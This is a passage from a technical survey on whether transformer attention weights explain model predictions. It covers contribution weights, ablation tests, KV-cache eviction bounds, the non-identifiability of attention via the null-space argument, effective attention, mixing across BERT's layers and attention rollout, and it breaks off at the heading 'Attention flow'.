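Across heads, they compare each vector with the output of the whole layer:

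$$\hat{c}(h,i,j) = \frac{a(h,i,j) \; u(h,j) \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

Adding up the second formula over all heads and tokens gives one, because the weighted vectors add up to o_i:

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j} \hat{c}(h,i,j) = \frac{\left(\sum_{h}\sum_{j} a(h,i,j) \, u(h,j)\right) \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = 1$$

By the same argument, the first formula sums to one within each head. Unlike attention weights, the individual terms can be negative or greater than one. Writing the dot product in terms of lengths and an angle shows why:

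$$\hat{c}(h,i,j) = a(h,i,j) \times \frac{\lVert u(h,j) \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos\left(u(h,j),\, o_i\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the token's vector points in the same direction as the output, 0 when the two are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The other two factors are never negative, so the cosine determines the product's sign.

In the two-head example, the squared length of the output is 0.9² + 0.2² = 0.85. A's contribution weight is (1.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.85 = 1.93, and B's is (−0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.85 = −0.93. They sum to one in the way that a company's profit can consist of 193% from one division and a loss of 93% from another. Separating the heads gives:

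| Token and head | Attention weight | Contribution within the head | Contribution across heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, head 1 | 0.9 | 0.997 | 1.906 |
| B, head 1 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| A, head 2 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| B, head 2 | 0.9 | 0.988 | −0.953 |

B supplies nearly all of head 2's output, but that output points away from the layer's total output. The single-head formula can't show this because it compares a token only with others in the same head.

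For the two tokens, the four measures give:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight × length | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| Distance from the output (simplified) | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution weight across heads | 1.93 | −0.93 |

Contribution weights can also miss a token's effect on the output. Suppose three tokens contribute (1, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). The output is (1, 0), so the contribution weights are 1, 0 and 0, but removing the second token's vector would change the output to (1, −5). A contribution weight of zero can therefore mean that a token adds nothing, or that it adds a large vector at right angles to the output that another token cancels. The formula also divides by the squared length of the output, so contribution weights become very large when the heads nearly cancel and are undefined when they cancel completely.

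### Removing value vectors by rank

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well their measure ranks tokens in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, four open language models that generate text from left to right. They compared it with three simpler measures: the attention weight, the weight times length, and the weight times length divided by the length of the layer's output. The test had four steps:

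1. For each head and token, average the measure over all positions from that token onwards. For contribution weights, use the absolute value.
2. In each layer, rank the projected value vectors by this average.
3. Set a chosen share of the vectors to zero, from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and let the change carry through to later layers.
4. Measure the change in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token.

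If a ranking is good, removing the top vectors should do a lot of damage and removing the bottom ones should do little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests for every model and every share removed. Raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by length improved the ranking, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and adding direction helped most. The order was much the same on educational web pages, though raw weights behaved somewhat differently in DeepSeek-7B when its top vectors were removed.

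Task accuracy followed the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B answered exam questions (MMLU), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and problems about what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) with the lowest-ranked vectors removed. Ranking by contribution weight allowed more vectors to be removed before accuracy fell.

Like Ferrando and colleagues' results, these show that direction adds a good deal to weight and length, here in a very different kind of model. It isn't clear that contribution weights are the best way to include direction, because the distance measure was not among the four compared. Cunningham and Muça Cirone reject that measure on theoretical grounds, since distances don't add up to the output and don't separate tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. But they ranked tokens by absolute value, so they did not test whether the sign is useful either.

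A more serious objection is that the test changes the quantity that the measure describes. Setting u(h,j) to zero subtracts a(h,i,j) u(h,j) from the layer's output, and the contribution weight is the share of the output that this removes along the output's original direction. For instance, removing A's vector in head 1 subtracts 1.906 times the output along that direction, which reverses the output's component in that direction.

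The result is still informative, because the researchers measured perplexity at the end of the model, and the algebra doesn't guarantee that a change in one layer will affect it. Weight times length is the exact length of the vector that each removal subtracts, so it should have done at least as well if only the size of each change mattered. It did worse probably because vectors pointing along the output add up when many are removed together, while vectors at right angles to it point in many directions and partly cancel. If this is right, contribution weights identify sets of vectors that sustain a layer's output, which the models need to predict text. Average perplexity can't show which token led to a particular answer.

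The main test also left out tokens that resemble attention sinks, which receive large weights but add little. It excluded any token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the marker at the start of the text. In a separate test without this exclusion, ranking by raw attention put the sinks at the top, and removing them made the models collapse immediately. The test treats more damage as a sign of a better ranking, so by its own standard raw weights ranked tokens better in that test. Cunningham and Muça Cirone see the collapse as a fault of the weights, because they single out tokens with no meaning of their own. That is reasonable if importance means carrying information from the text, but the models still depend on the sinks, since they fail without them.

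Finally, the result depends somewhat on how scores from different layers are compared. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the scale and density of attribution scores can affect tests of faithfulness. Ranking within each layer avoids comparing scales between layers. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone used a single ranking for the whole model instead, contribution weights still led in most conditions, but by less, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

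### How much each factor explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also asked which of the three factors accounts for the differences between contributions. For each regression, they sampled five million values from Llama-3.1-8B and modeled the contribution weight from one factor or the product of two. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²) for tokens after the first. The first token usually acts as a sink and follows a different pattern.

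| Factors | Web pages | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| All three | 1 (by definition) | 1 (by definition) |

On web pages, attention weight alone explains 45% of the variance in contribution weights, and attention weight times cosine explains 83%. Both weight and cosine are factors of the contribution weight, so the second figure would be high even if contribution weights had nothing to do with the model's predictions. It is therefore not evidence that contribution weights capture importance.

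The table shows how far a heat map departs from the contributions within a layer. For tokens after the first, the attention weight is the best single predictor of contribution, but it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Most of the rest comes from the direction of the projected value vector rather than its length. Attention is also only weakly correlated with the other two factors (−0.29 with relative length and 0.15 with the size of the cosine, on a logarithmic scale), so readers cannot infer a token's direction from its weight. The average cosine across all the token pairs examined was about 0.01. The typical projected value vector is therefore nearly perpendicular to the output, and a large part of what a layer adds up cancels out.

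### Discarding tokens from a model's memory

Engineers face a practical version of the same problem. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself. To save space, many systems discard the tokens that have received the least attention. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, worked out exactly how much this changes a head's output. If v_j is the token's value vector, a_j its weight and z the attended representation, then discarding it and rescaling the other weights to sum to one moves the output by

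$$\frac{a_j}{1 - a_j} \, \lVert v_j - z \rVert$$

Goel and colleagues treat a token as more important the further its vector lies from the output, whereas Ferrando and colleagues treat it as more important the closer it lies, because they are measuring different things. Goel and colleagues use the unweighted vector to find out how much the output would change without the token, while Ferrando and colleagues use the weighted vector to find out how much of the output the token supplied. For example, if a token's value vector equals the output, its contribution weight within the head equals its attention weight, which may be large. Yet discarding the token changes nothing, because the remaining tokens already average to the same vector.

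Goel and colleagues added this formula to three methods that choose which tokens to discard by attention alone, and tested them on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy on long-document tasks generally improved, by more than 30% for the method that gained most. They also tried a version that needs less computation because it replaces z with the unweighted average of all the value vectors. The best combination in the long-document tests on the Llama models used this version, so knowing roughly where a vector lies may be enough in practice.

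Attention weights still put a limit on the damage. Suppose a system discards tokens with a total weight of ε. Let z_R be the weighted average of the value vectors it keeps and z_E that of the vectors it discards. The full output is (1 − ε) z_R + ε z_E, and the output after discarding is z_R, so the error is

$$\lVert z - z_R \rVert = \epsilon \, \lVert z_E - z_R \rVert \le 2C\epsilon$$

where C is the length of the longest value vector. *ForesightKV* (2026) uses this bound to argue that a system should discard as little attention weight as possible. *MomentKV* (2026) concentrates on the other factor, pointing out that z_E and z_R can point in substantially different directions. Both are right. A small discarded weight guarantees a small error if no value vector is very long, but two sets of tokens with the same total weight can cause very different errors.

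Attention weights and the lengths of the value vectors are not enough to determine the output. *Error Certificates for KV-Cache Eviction via Randomized Design* (2026) shows that a system which chooses what to discard by a fixed rule that ignores the values cannot reliably estimate the resulting error from what it kept. The proof still holds if the rule uses the length of each value vector, because rotating a discarded vector preserves its length but changes the output.

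### From the layer's output to the prediction

All these measures treat the attention weights as fixed, although a token also affects the weights through its key. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the simplifications that let researchers split a prediction into parts that add up. It also describes a method, AttnLRP, that drops the assumption and passes some of the credit back to the queries and keys. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that weights and their corrected versions cover only one part of a layer. Its alternative, Value Zeroing, sets a token's value vector to zero and measures the change after the whole layer, including the feed-forward network. This requires running the model many times.

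Even a perfect account of a layer's output doesn't explain the prediction, because the direction of that output may not be the direction that matters for the answer. In the two-head example, suppose the classifier uses only the second coordinate. A and B each add 0.1 to it, so they matter equally, although their contribution weights are 1.93 and −0.93. If the classifier instead counts the first coordinate as evidence against a class, A lowers that class's score and B raises it.

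The remedy is to project each contribution onto the vector that the model uses to score a particular word, as researchers did for "Google" and "Apple" in GPT-2 small. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies this step to each token in each layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) tests whether the projection improves on attention weights in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. The models had to infer each answer from a relevant sentence hidden in a long text. If the answer is "Yuki", for example, a head may have to read "Eiffel Tower" and add a vector that raises the score of "Yuki".

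Gema and colleagues scored each head by how much more it raised the correct answer's score from the relevant sentence than from the rest of the text. As a control, they repeated the procedure with attention weights in place of contributions. They disabled the top heads in each ranking and measured how much the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones. With 50 heads disabled in Qwen3-8B, the overlap fell from 0.401 to 0.000 using contributions and to 0.148 using weights. In Qwen3-32B, it fell to 0.077 and 0.346, respectively. Contributions also did better in Gemma-3-12B, and two models showed little difference. Weights did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118 using weights and 0.369 using contributions.

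The circularity objection applies here too, since removing heads that raise the answer's score will lower it. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled other heads that raised the score just as strongly, but mainly from other parts of the text, and the answers hardly changed. They also disabled heads by replacing their queries with average ones, which stops a head from selecting the right tokens but leaves its value vectors in place. This makes their evidence stronger than simply subtracting the measured contribution would, but the evidence is about heads, so it supports token scores only indirectly.

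*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives another reason to look at the answer's direction. It removed sentences from the passages that accompany yes-or-no questions and compared how the internal vectors of different models changed. The size of the change agreed closely across models (r² = 0.86), but its direction relative to the answer did not (r² = 0.20). A measure based on size could therefore be almost the same for two models whose answers change quite differently when the same sentence is removed.

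The coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned for each head also improve on raw weights, without using value vectors. A coefficient can reflect how strongly a head usually affects the output, but not how this effect varies between tokens in the same head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't include this method in their comparison, so it is unclear how much value vectors would add once each head's weights have been scaled by its coefficient.

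## When different weights give the same output

The contribution measures all use a head's weights to calculate what each token added to the output. Recovering the weights from the output is harder, because different weights can produce the same output. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens. They call a head's attention weights identifiable for a given text if no other weights would give the same output.

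Suppose a head attends to three tokens with one-dimensional value vectors of −1, 0 and 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, its output is −0.1 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.2. Weights of 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55 also give 0.2. A heat map would highlight the middle token in the first case and hardly show it in the second, yet the rest of the model would receive the same number.

In the "a dull film" classifier, the three encoder vectors each have two coordinates and don't lie on one line, so only one set of weights gives the weighted sum (1.27, −0.31). Many other sets would give the same prediction, because the classifier reduces that sum to a single number. Alternative weights count against identifiability only if they preserve the weighted sum. This is a stricter condition than the one for adversarial weights in recurrent classifiers, which only had to preserve the prediction.

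### The null-space argument

Below, a_j and u_j stand for the weights and projected value vectors of one head at one position. Brunner and colleagues' argument has five steps:

1. The head adds the sum of a_j u_j over the n tokens to the layer's output.
2. The head's value matrix reduces each token to d_v coordinates, and its block of the output matrix expands these to the full model width. Expanding them adds no new dimensions, so the n vectors u_j span at most d_v dimensions.
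3. Adding δ_j to each weight leaves the output unchanged if the sum of δ_j u_j is zero. This amounts to at most d_v independent equations in n unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least n − d_v dimensions, called the null space.
4. The new weights must still sum to one, so the δ_j must sum to zero. This adds one equation and leaves at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions.
5. The new weights can't be negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so any solution works once it is small enough.

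For the three tokens, the weights can change in only 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 direction, (1, −2, 1), without changing the output. Adding 0.25 times this direction turns the weights (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) into (0.35, 0.1, 0.55).

The base version of BERT has a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, so d_v is 64. With 128 tokens, a row of weights that must sum to one can change in 127 independent directions. At least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 of these, about half, leave the head's output unchanged. With 65 tokens or fewer, the argument yields no such directions. In a model with a left-to-right mask, the argument doesn't apply to the first 65 positions of any text, because those positions have too few weights to vary.

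With a single head of the full width, 768, free directions would not be guaranteed until the text reached 770 tokens, which is more than BERT accepts. The weights are therefore non-unique at ordinary lengths because the layer is divided into heads. For a 128-token text, twelve heads compute twelve rows of weights per position, with 12 × 127 = 1,524 free numbers in total. The layer's output has only 768 coordinates, so the difference is 756, or 63 per head.

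The count doesn't show how much the weights can change. If the three tokens have weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the largest weight can only vary between 0.97 and 0.985 before another weight reaches zero, a difference that wouldn't be visible on a heat map. But if the weight of 0.98 is on the middle token, it can fall to zero, because weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give the same output. The range depends on whether a mixture of the other tokens' vectors can replace the vector with the large weight.

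### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They split a row of weights into a part inside the null space and a part at right angles to it, and call the second part effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{null space}}(a)$$

Both sets of weights in the three-token example have the same effective attention, (−0.1, 0, 0.1), which also gives an output of 0.2. These values include a negative number and sum to zero because the projection uses the null space from step 3 without requiring the weights to sum to one. Brunner and colleagues left that requirement out deliberately. They argue that the null space alone separates what affects the output from what doesn't, and that the signs may be informative.

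Effective attention is less faithful to individual tokens than its name suggests. Anything at right angles to the null space has the form

$$a^{\perp}_j = u_j \cdot g$$

where g is a vector that depends on the head's output and on all the value vectors together, but is the same for every token. A token's own weight therefore matters only through the output. If two tokens have identical value vectors, they get identical effective weights, even if the head gave one of them 0.9 and the other almost nothing. In the three-token example, the token with value −1 lowered the output by 0.1, but its effective weight of −0.1 implies that it raised the output by 0.1. Effective attention is the smallest set of numbers, measured by Euclidean length, that reproduces the output, and it needn't resemble the weights that the head used.

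In BERT, raw weights on the separator peak in the middle layers, but Brunner and colleagues found that this peak disappears in effective attention. The formula explains this result, because separators tend to have short value vectors when their weights are large, and a short u_j gives a small effective weight. On Wikipedia passages, raw and effective weights were identical up to 64 tokens, as the theory requires, and became less correlated as the passages grew longer.

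Sun and Marasović (2021) made a larger comparison in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, using BERT trained on five language tasks. They treated each head's weights for a text as a square image and used a neural network to sort the images by pattern. In a vertical pattern, most positions put weight on the same token, usually a separator. In a block pattern, the words of a sentence put weight on each other. The table shows the estimated percentage of images with each pattern.

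| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

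Vertical patterns became less common on every task, and block patterns became much more common on the four tasks that compare two texts. In the last layer, weight generally shifted from separators and punctuation to nouns, pronouns and verbs. The starting token, which the classifier reads, kept its weight. This contradicts a single example from Brunner and colleagues, in which that weight vanished, though they had warned against generalising from it. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention over raw weights for studying transformers.

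Their percentages need some caution. The sorting network had learned from raw weights, which, unlike effective attention, are never negative. Also, in a text of 64 tokens or fewer, effective attention is the same as raw attention unless the text's value vectors happen to be linearly dependent. MRPC examples average only 58 tokens according to Brunner and colleagues, so a drop from 31.8% to 13.0% is surprisingly large, possibly because the calculation included the padding that fills shorter texts up to 128 positions. That would add alternative weights that fall on padding, which BERT's mask prevents.

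In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to turn effective attention back into proper weights. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum, so the result always sums to one. They also claim to prove that it is never negative, but the three-token example contradicts this, since weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The middle token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.33, so efficient attention isn't a reliable guide to individual tokens either.

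### Weights that queries and keys can produce

A head may still be unable to compute weights that satisfy all five steps. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) raised this objection. A head's scores are dot products of queries and keys with d_k coordinates, so its n × n table of scores has rank at most d_k. An arbitrary alternative set of weights usually needs a table of rank n − 1 or more.

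Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, had already shown that d_k can limit which weights a head can produce. If d_k is at least n and the token vectors are linearly independent, suitable query and key matrices can produce any table of positive weights. If d_k is smaller than n, no query and key matrices can produce some tables. In the paper's smallest example, d_k is 1 and two tokens have the vectors 1 and 0. The token with vector 0 always has a query of 0, so its two weights are always 0.5.

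How much this restricts the alternatives depends on what is allowed to change. For a text of 128 tokens with d_k = d_v = 64, subtracting the number of equations from the number of free dimensions gives:

| What may change | Free dimensions | Equations for the same output | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at one position | 127 | 64 | 63 |
| Only the query at one position | 64 | 64 | 0 |
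| All weights at all positions | 16,256 | 8,192 | 8,064 |
| All queries and keys | 12,224 | 8,192 | 4,032 |

With the keys fixed, a query's 64 coordinates determine the weights, so the weights it can produce form a set of at most 64 dimensions. Matching the output leaves none of these dimensions free. A few isolated sets of other weights may give the same output, but a continuous range of them is unlikely.

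In the last row, the queries and keys have 2 × 128 × 64 = 16,384 coordinates, but many changes to them leave the weights the same. Rotating or rescaling the queries and making the compensating change to the keys accounts for 64² = 4,096 dimensions. (*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes the same redundancy in a head's parameter matrices.) Adding one vector to every key accounts for another 64, because it changes all the scores at a position equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. This leaves 12,224 dimensions, so the objection halves the number of free directions but doesn't eliminate them. The count describes the typical case and may not hold for a particular text.

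Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their objection on a trained sentiment classifier. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives per review that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions. The head couldn't have produced any of them, because each needed a score table of full rank, above the limit of 64. The test shows that most alternatives are unreachable, but random sampling would almost certainly miss the reachable ones even if there were many, because they form a set with fewer dimensions than the full set. Bhardwaj and colleagues only postulate that reachable alternatives are hard to find, and they prove that such alternatives exist if the softmax is left out.

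They also suggest that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable, and the dimension count supports this. With keys of 32 coordinates, the queries and keys provide 32 × 223 = 7,136 dimensions, fewer than the 8,192 equations.

### A layer with wider value vectors

Bhardwaj and colleagues' other remedy is to remove the cause of the non-uniqueness. Their changed layer gives each of its eight heads value vectors of the full model width, 512, and adds the heads' outputs together instead of placing them end to end. In film reviews, the null space of a regular head appeared after 64 tokens, while that of a changed head stayed empty up to about 380. (The theoretical limit is higher, but the token vectors in long reviews aren't all linearly independent.)

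They trained classifiers with one such layer on ten datasets and varied the size of the keys. Four of the datasets show the range of results, as test accuracy:

| Dataset | Regular, d_k = 1 | Regular, d_k = 64 | Changed, d_k = 1 | Changed, d_k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.884 | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.877 |
| SST | 0.643 | 0.574 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| SNLI | 0.675 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.663 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.695 | 0.616 | 0.697 | 0.688 |

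With 64-coordinate keys, the changed layer was more accurate on all ten datasets, though it has more parameters. In the regular layer, single-coordinate keys beat 64-coordinate keys on every dataset. This probably reflects the tasks more than the remedy, since a head with single-coordinate keys can only order tokens along a line. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that harder tasks may need larger keys.

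In the changed layer, each head's output determines its weights uniquely, but the rest of the model receives only the sum of those outputs. At 128 tokens, eight heads have 8 × 127 = 1,016 free weights per position, while the sum has 512 coordinates. That leaves at least 504 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the sum. A regular layer of the same width also leaves 8 × 63 = 504. In the changed layer, one head's weights can vary as long as another's compensate.

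### One text and many texts

These counts all concern a single text. A head uses the same query and key matrices for every text, so a change that preserves its output on one text will generally alter its output on others. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies models with one attention layer that output a single number. It proves that if two such models give the same output on every possible three-token input, they have the same heads, once we merge heads that always compute the same weights and drop those that add nothing to the output.

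*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives a procedure for recovering the weights of a single head whose value matrix has full rank d. Inputs of one token reveal the value matrix, because a lone token always has a weight of 1. An input of d + 1 tokens, for which n − d − 1 is zero, then provides just enough equations to solve for the weights, and the logarithms of their ratios give the scores. Both results are for one layer and inputs that a researcher can choose freely, so they don't extend directly to a deep language model reading ordinary text. But they show that the rule for computing weights can be unique even when the weights on each long text are not.

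### Whether the actual weights are still informative

The null-space argument shows only that other weights giving the same output exist, not that the model could have produced them or that the actual weights are uninformative. Whether the model could have produced them depends on whether we vary a single query, all the queries and keys of one text, or the parameters used for every text.

Even if the alternative weights were reachable, the actual weights would still be informative, because researchers can record them as the model computes them and don't have to infer them from the output. The actual weights also determine how the output changes when the value vectors change, whereas the alternatives match the output only for the current values. If the value of the third token in the example rises from 1 to 2, the output rises by that token's weight, which is 0.3 with the actual weights and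 0.55 with the alternative ones.

Non-uniqueness does refute the claim that the output required these particular weights. Naim and Asher consider this a serious problem, because they want explanations to support statements of the form "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different". Such statements are false for some changes, but they hold for the simplest ones. Moving a weight of ε from token j to token k changes the head's output by

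$$\varepsilon \, (u_k - u_j)$$

which is zero only if the two vectors are equal. When the value vectors have no special relationship to one another, a change that preserves the output has to alter at least d_v + 2 weights at once, or 66 in BERT. Two heat maps that differ on only a few words will therefore rarely be interchangeable.

In very long texts, many more sets of weights can give the same output. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* that an output vector would need about a million coordinates to distinguish every possible set of weights over a million tokens. They conclude that models should attend to a small selection of tokens. That result alone doesn't support the conclusion, because a head can't produce every possible set of weights. With the keys fixed, the weights depend only on the query, so those a head can produce form a set of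 at most d_k dimensions, however long the text is. An output of similar size could in principle distinguish them.

Their experiments are more relevant to whether actual weights carry information. They let a model use only the tokens with the largest weights, about one in 50, while it generated its answers. On difficult retrieval tasks with texts of 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-72B stayed within 3 points of its normal score, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38. The largest weights in the bigger model seem to identify most of what it needs, which would be hard to explain if the weights were arbitrary. In the smaller model, the many small weights together also matter. One token in 50 is still about 640 tokens, so the result is much stronger evidence that the weights can narrow down a long text than that they can rank individual words.

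## Self-attention in stacked layers: what a position stands for

Large attention weights can narrow a long text down to a few positions. Reading those positions as words assumes that the vector at position j still represents word j, which becomes less true in deeper layers. Self-attention returns one vector per position, and from the second layer on, the weights multiply vectors that already combine several words. This mixing would happen even in a transformer with one head per layer.

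### Mixing in transformers and in recurrent networks

Consider two layers with one head each, leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward networks. Let M₁ and M₂ be the products of each layer's value and output matrices, and a₁ and a₂ the attention weights. After layer 1, the vector at position k is

$$x'_k = x_k + \sum_j a_1(k,j) \, x_j M_1$$

Layer 2 then adds the following at position i:

$$\sum_k a_2(i,k) \, x'_k M_2 = \sum_j a_2(i,j) \, x_j M_2 + \sum_j \left( \sum_k a_2(i,k) \, a_1(k,j) \right) x_j M_1 M_2$$

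Word j contributes to position i in layer 2 directly through its own position, and indirectly through every position that attended to it in layer 1. A heat map of layer 2 shows only the direct weight, a₂(i,j). Suppose that in "a dull film", the position of "film" gives "dull" a weight of 0.9 in layer 1, and that in layer 2 position i gives "film" 0.9 and "dull" 0.05. The heat map highlights "film", but "dull" has an indirect weight of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

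Stacking layers causes this problem. In layer 1, each vector holds only a word's embedding and a position signal, so a weight on position j is a weight on word j. The averaging encoder has the same property, and its weights agreed much better with gradients than a BiLSTM's did. A single-layer transformer, like the film-review classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, doesn't have the problem.

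A BiLSTM also mixes information between positions, as Neely and colleagues point out, but it does so through its hidden state. Information about "dull" reaches the position of "film" this way, and no attention weight measures how much arrives. In a transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so every transfer has a weight, and one can try to trace a word through the layers.

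### How much of a word survives in BERT

Brunner and colleagues, who developed the null-space argument, also measured the mixing in BERT's 12 layers. They used 408 sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens. For each layer, they computed how sensitive the vector e_j at position j is to each word's embedding x_i, and expressed this as a share:

$$c(i,j) = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

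| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own word | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another word has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

A share of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. In every layer, most of the rest came from neighbouring words on average, although the share from distant words grew in later layers. A highlighted position in BERT's last layer is therefore a better guide to a stretch of text than to a single word. These shares measure sensitivity to small changes, so they don't show exactly how much of the vector each word supplied.

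Another test by Brunner and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into the original embeddings, then looked for the closest match among the words of the same text. This identified 93% of the tokens. Without a trained map, vectors stayed close to their own embeddings up to layer 4 and then drifted away steadily. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, so BERT seems to keep a word's identity but encode it differently in later layers.

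The two results are compatible because picking one word out of 58 takes less than six bits, and a vector of 768 numbers can hold far more. For someone reading a heat map, how much of the vector comes from the original word matters more than whether the word can be identified from it. An attention weight multiplies the whole vector, and the head's value matrix determines which part is passed on. With the same weight of 0.9, the head could pass on the word itself or information the position had gathered from its neighbours.

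*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) offers some further evidence of mixing. It replaced single tokens in 500 texts, choosing the replacements that disturbed BERT least, and compared the vectors before and after. The average difference grew with each layer except the last.

### Attention rollout

Since each transfer between positions has a weight, one can multiply the weights along a path to estimate how much of a word reaches a later layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, turned this idea into a method called attention rollout:

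1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads. This gives one n × n matrix W per layer.
2. Account for the residual connection by replacing W with A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Multiply the adjusted matrices of all the layers, from the top layer down to the input.

The entry for position i and word j in the final matrix is the product of the weights along a path between them, summed over all such paths.

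Take two tokens and two layers in a model that generates text from left to right, so that position 1 can attend only to itself. Position 2 has mean weights of (0.5, 0.5) in layer 1 and (0.2, 0.8) in layer 2. Assigning half of each step to the residual connection gives:

| | Mean weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Layer 1, position 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.75) |
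| Layer 2, position 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.9) |

Token 1 reaches position 2 of layer 2 by two paths. The path through position 1 carries 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the path through position 2 carries 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. Its share is therefore 0.325, while a heat map of layer 2 would show 0.2. (Without the mask, if position 1 also had weights of (0.5, 0.5) in layer 1, the share would be 0.30.)

This result depends heavily on the choice of one half. If attention contributes a fraction λ of each step and the residual connection contributes the rest, token 1's share is 0.7λ − 0.1λ². That is 0.14 for λ = 0.2, 0.325 for λ = 0.5 and 0.6 for λ = 1. Abnar and Zuidema chose one half because the layer adds its input and its attention output with equal coefficients. But the two vectors can have very different lengths, in which case their shares aren't equal.

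Rollout makes several other assumptions:

- Words combine linearly, in proportion to the attention weights alone. This ignores the length and direction of the value vectors.
- The mean over heads is an adequate summary, which is exact only if the heads share one value-output matrix.
- The feed-forward networks don't change the shares. They don't move information between positions, but they can amplify or erase what a position has collected.

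Ferrando and colleagues relaxed the assumption about value vectors by multiplying measured contributions, instead of attention weights, through the layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies rollout to a transformer that predicts a single number. It treats rollout as a description of how attention would spread information under these assumptions, not as an account of how the model's vectors change.

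Rollout also produces the same map whatever the model predicts, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes in its study of image classifiers. In a film review, rollout can't distinguish words that support "negative" from words that support "positive".

In models with a left-to-right mask, the method also favours earlier tokens. Suppose position 2 gives positions 1 and 2 a weight of 0.5 each in all 12 layers. Its adjusted weight on itself is then 0.75 in each layer, so token 2's final share is 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03 and token 1's is 0.97. Token 1's share grows with each layer because information can pass from token 1 to position 2 but never back. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a mask, and warned that anyone using the method on other models should first correct for this bias.

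In *AtMan* (2023), an adapted version of rollout performed badly on a generative model. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, its mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the method the paper proposes. This is the paper's evaluation of its own method, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. On images, rollout's highlights were concentrated on the last two patches, which the paper suggests may be due to the mask.

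### Attention flow

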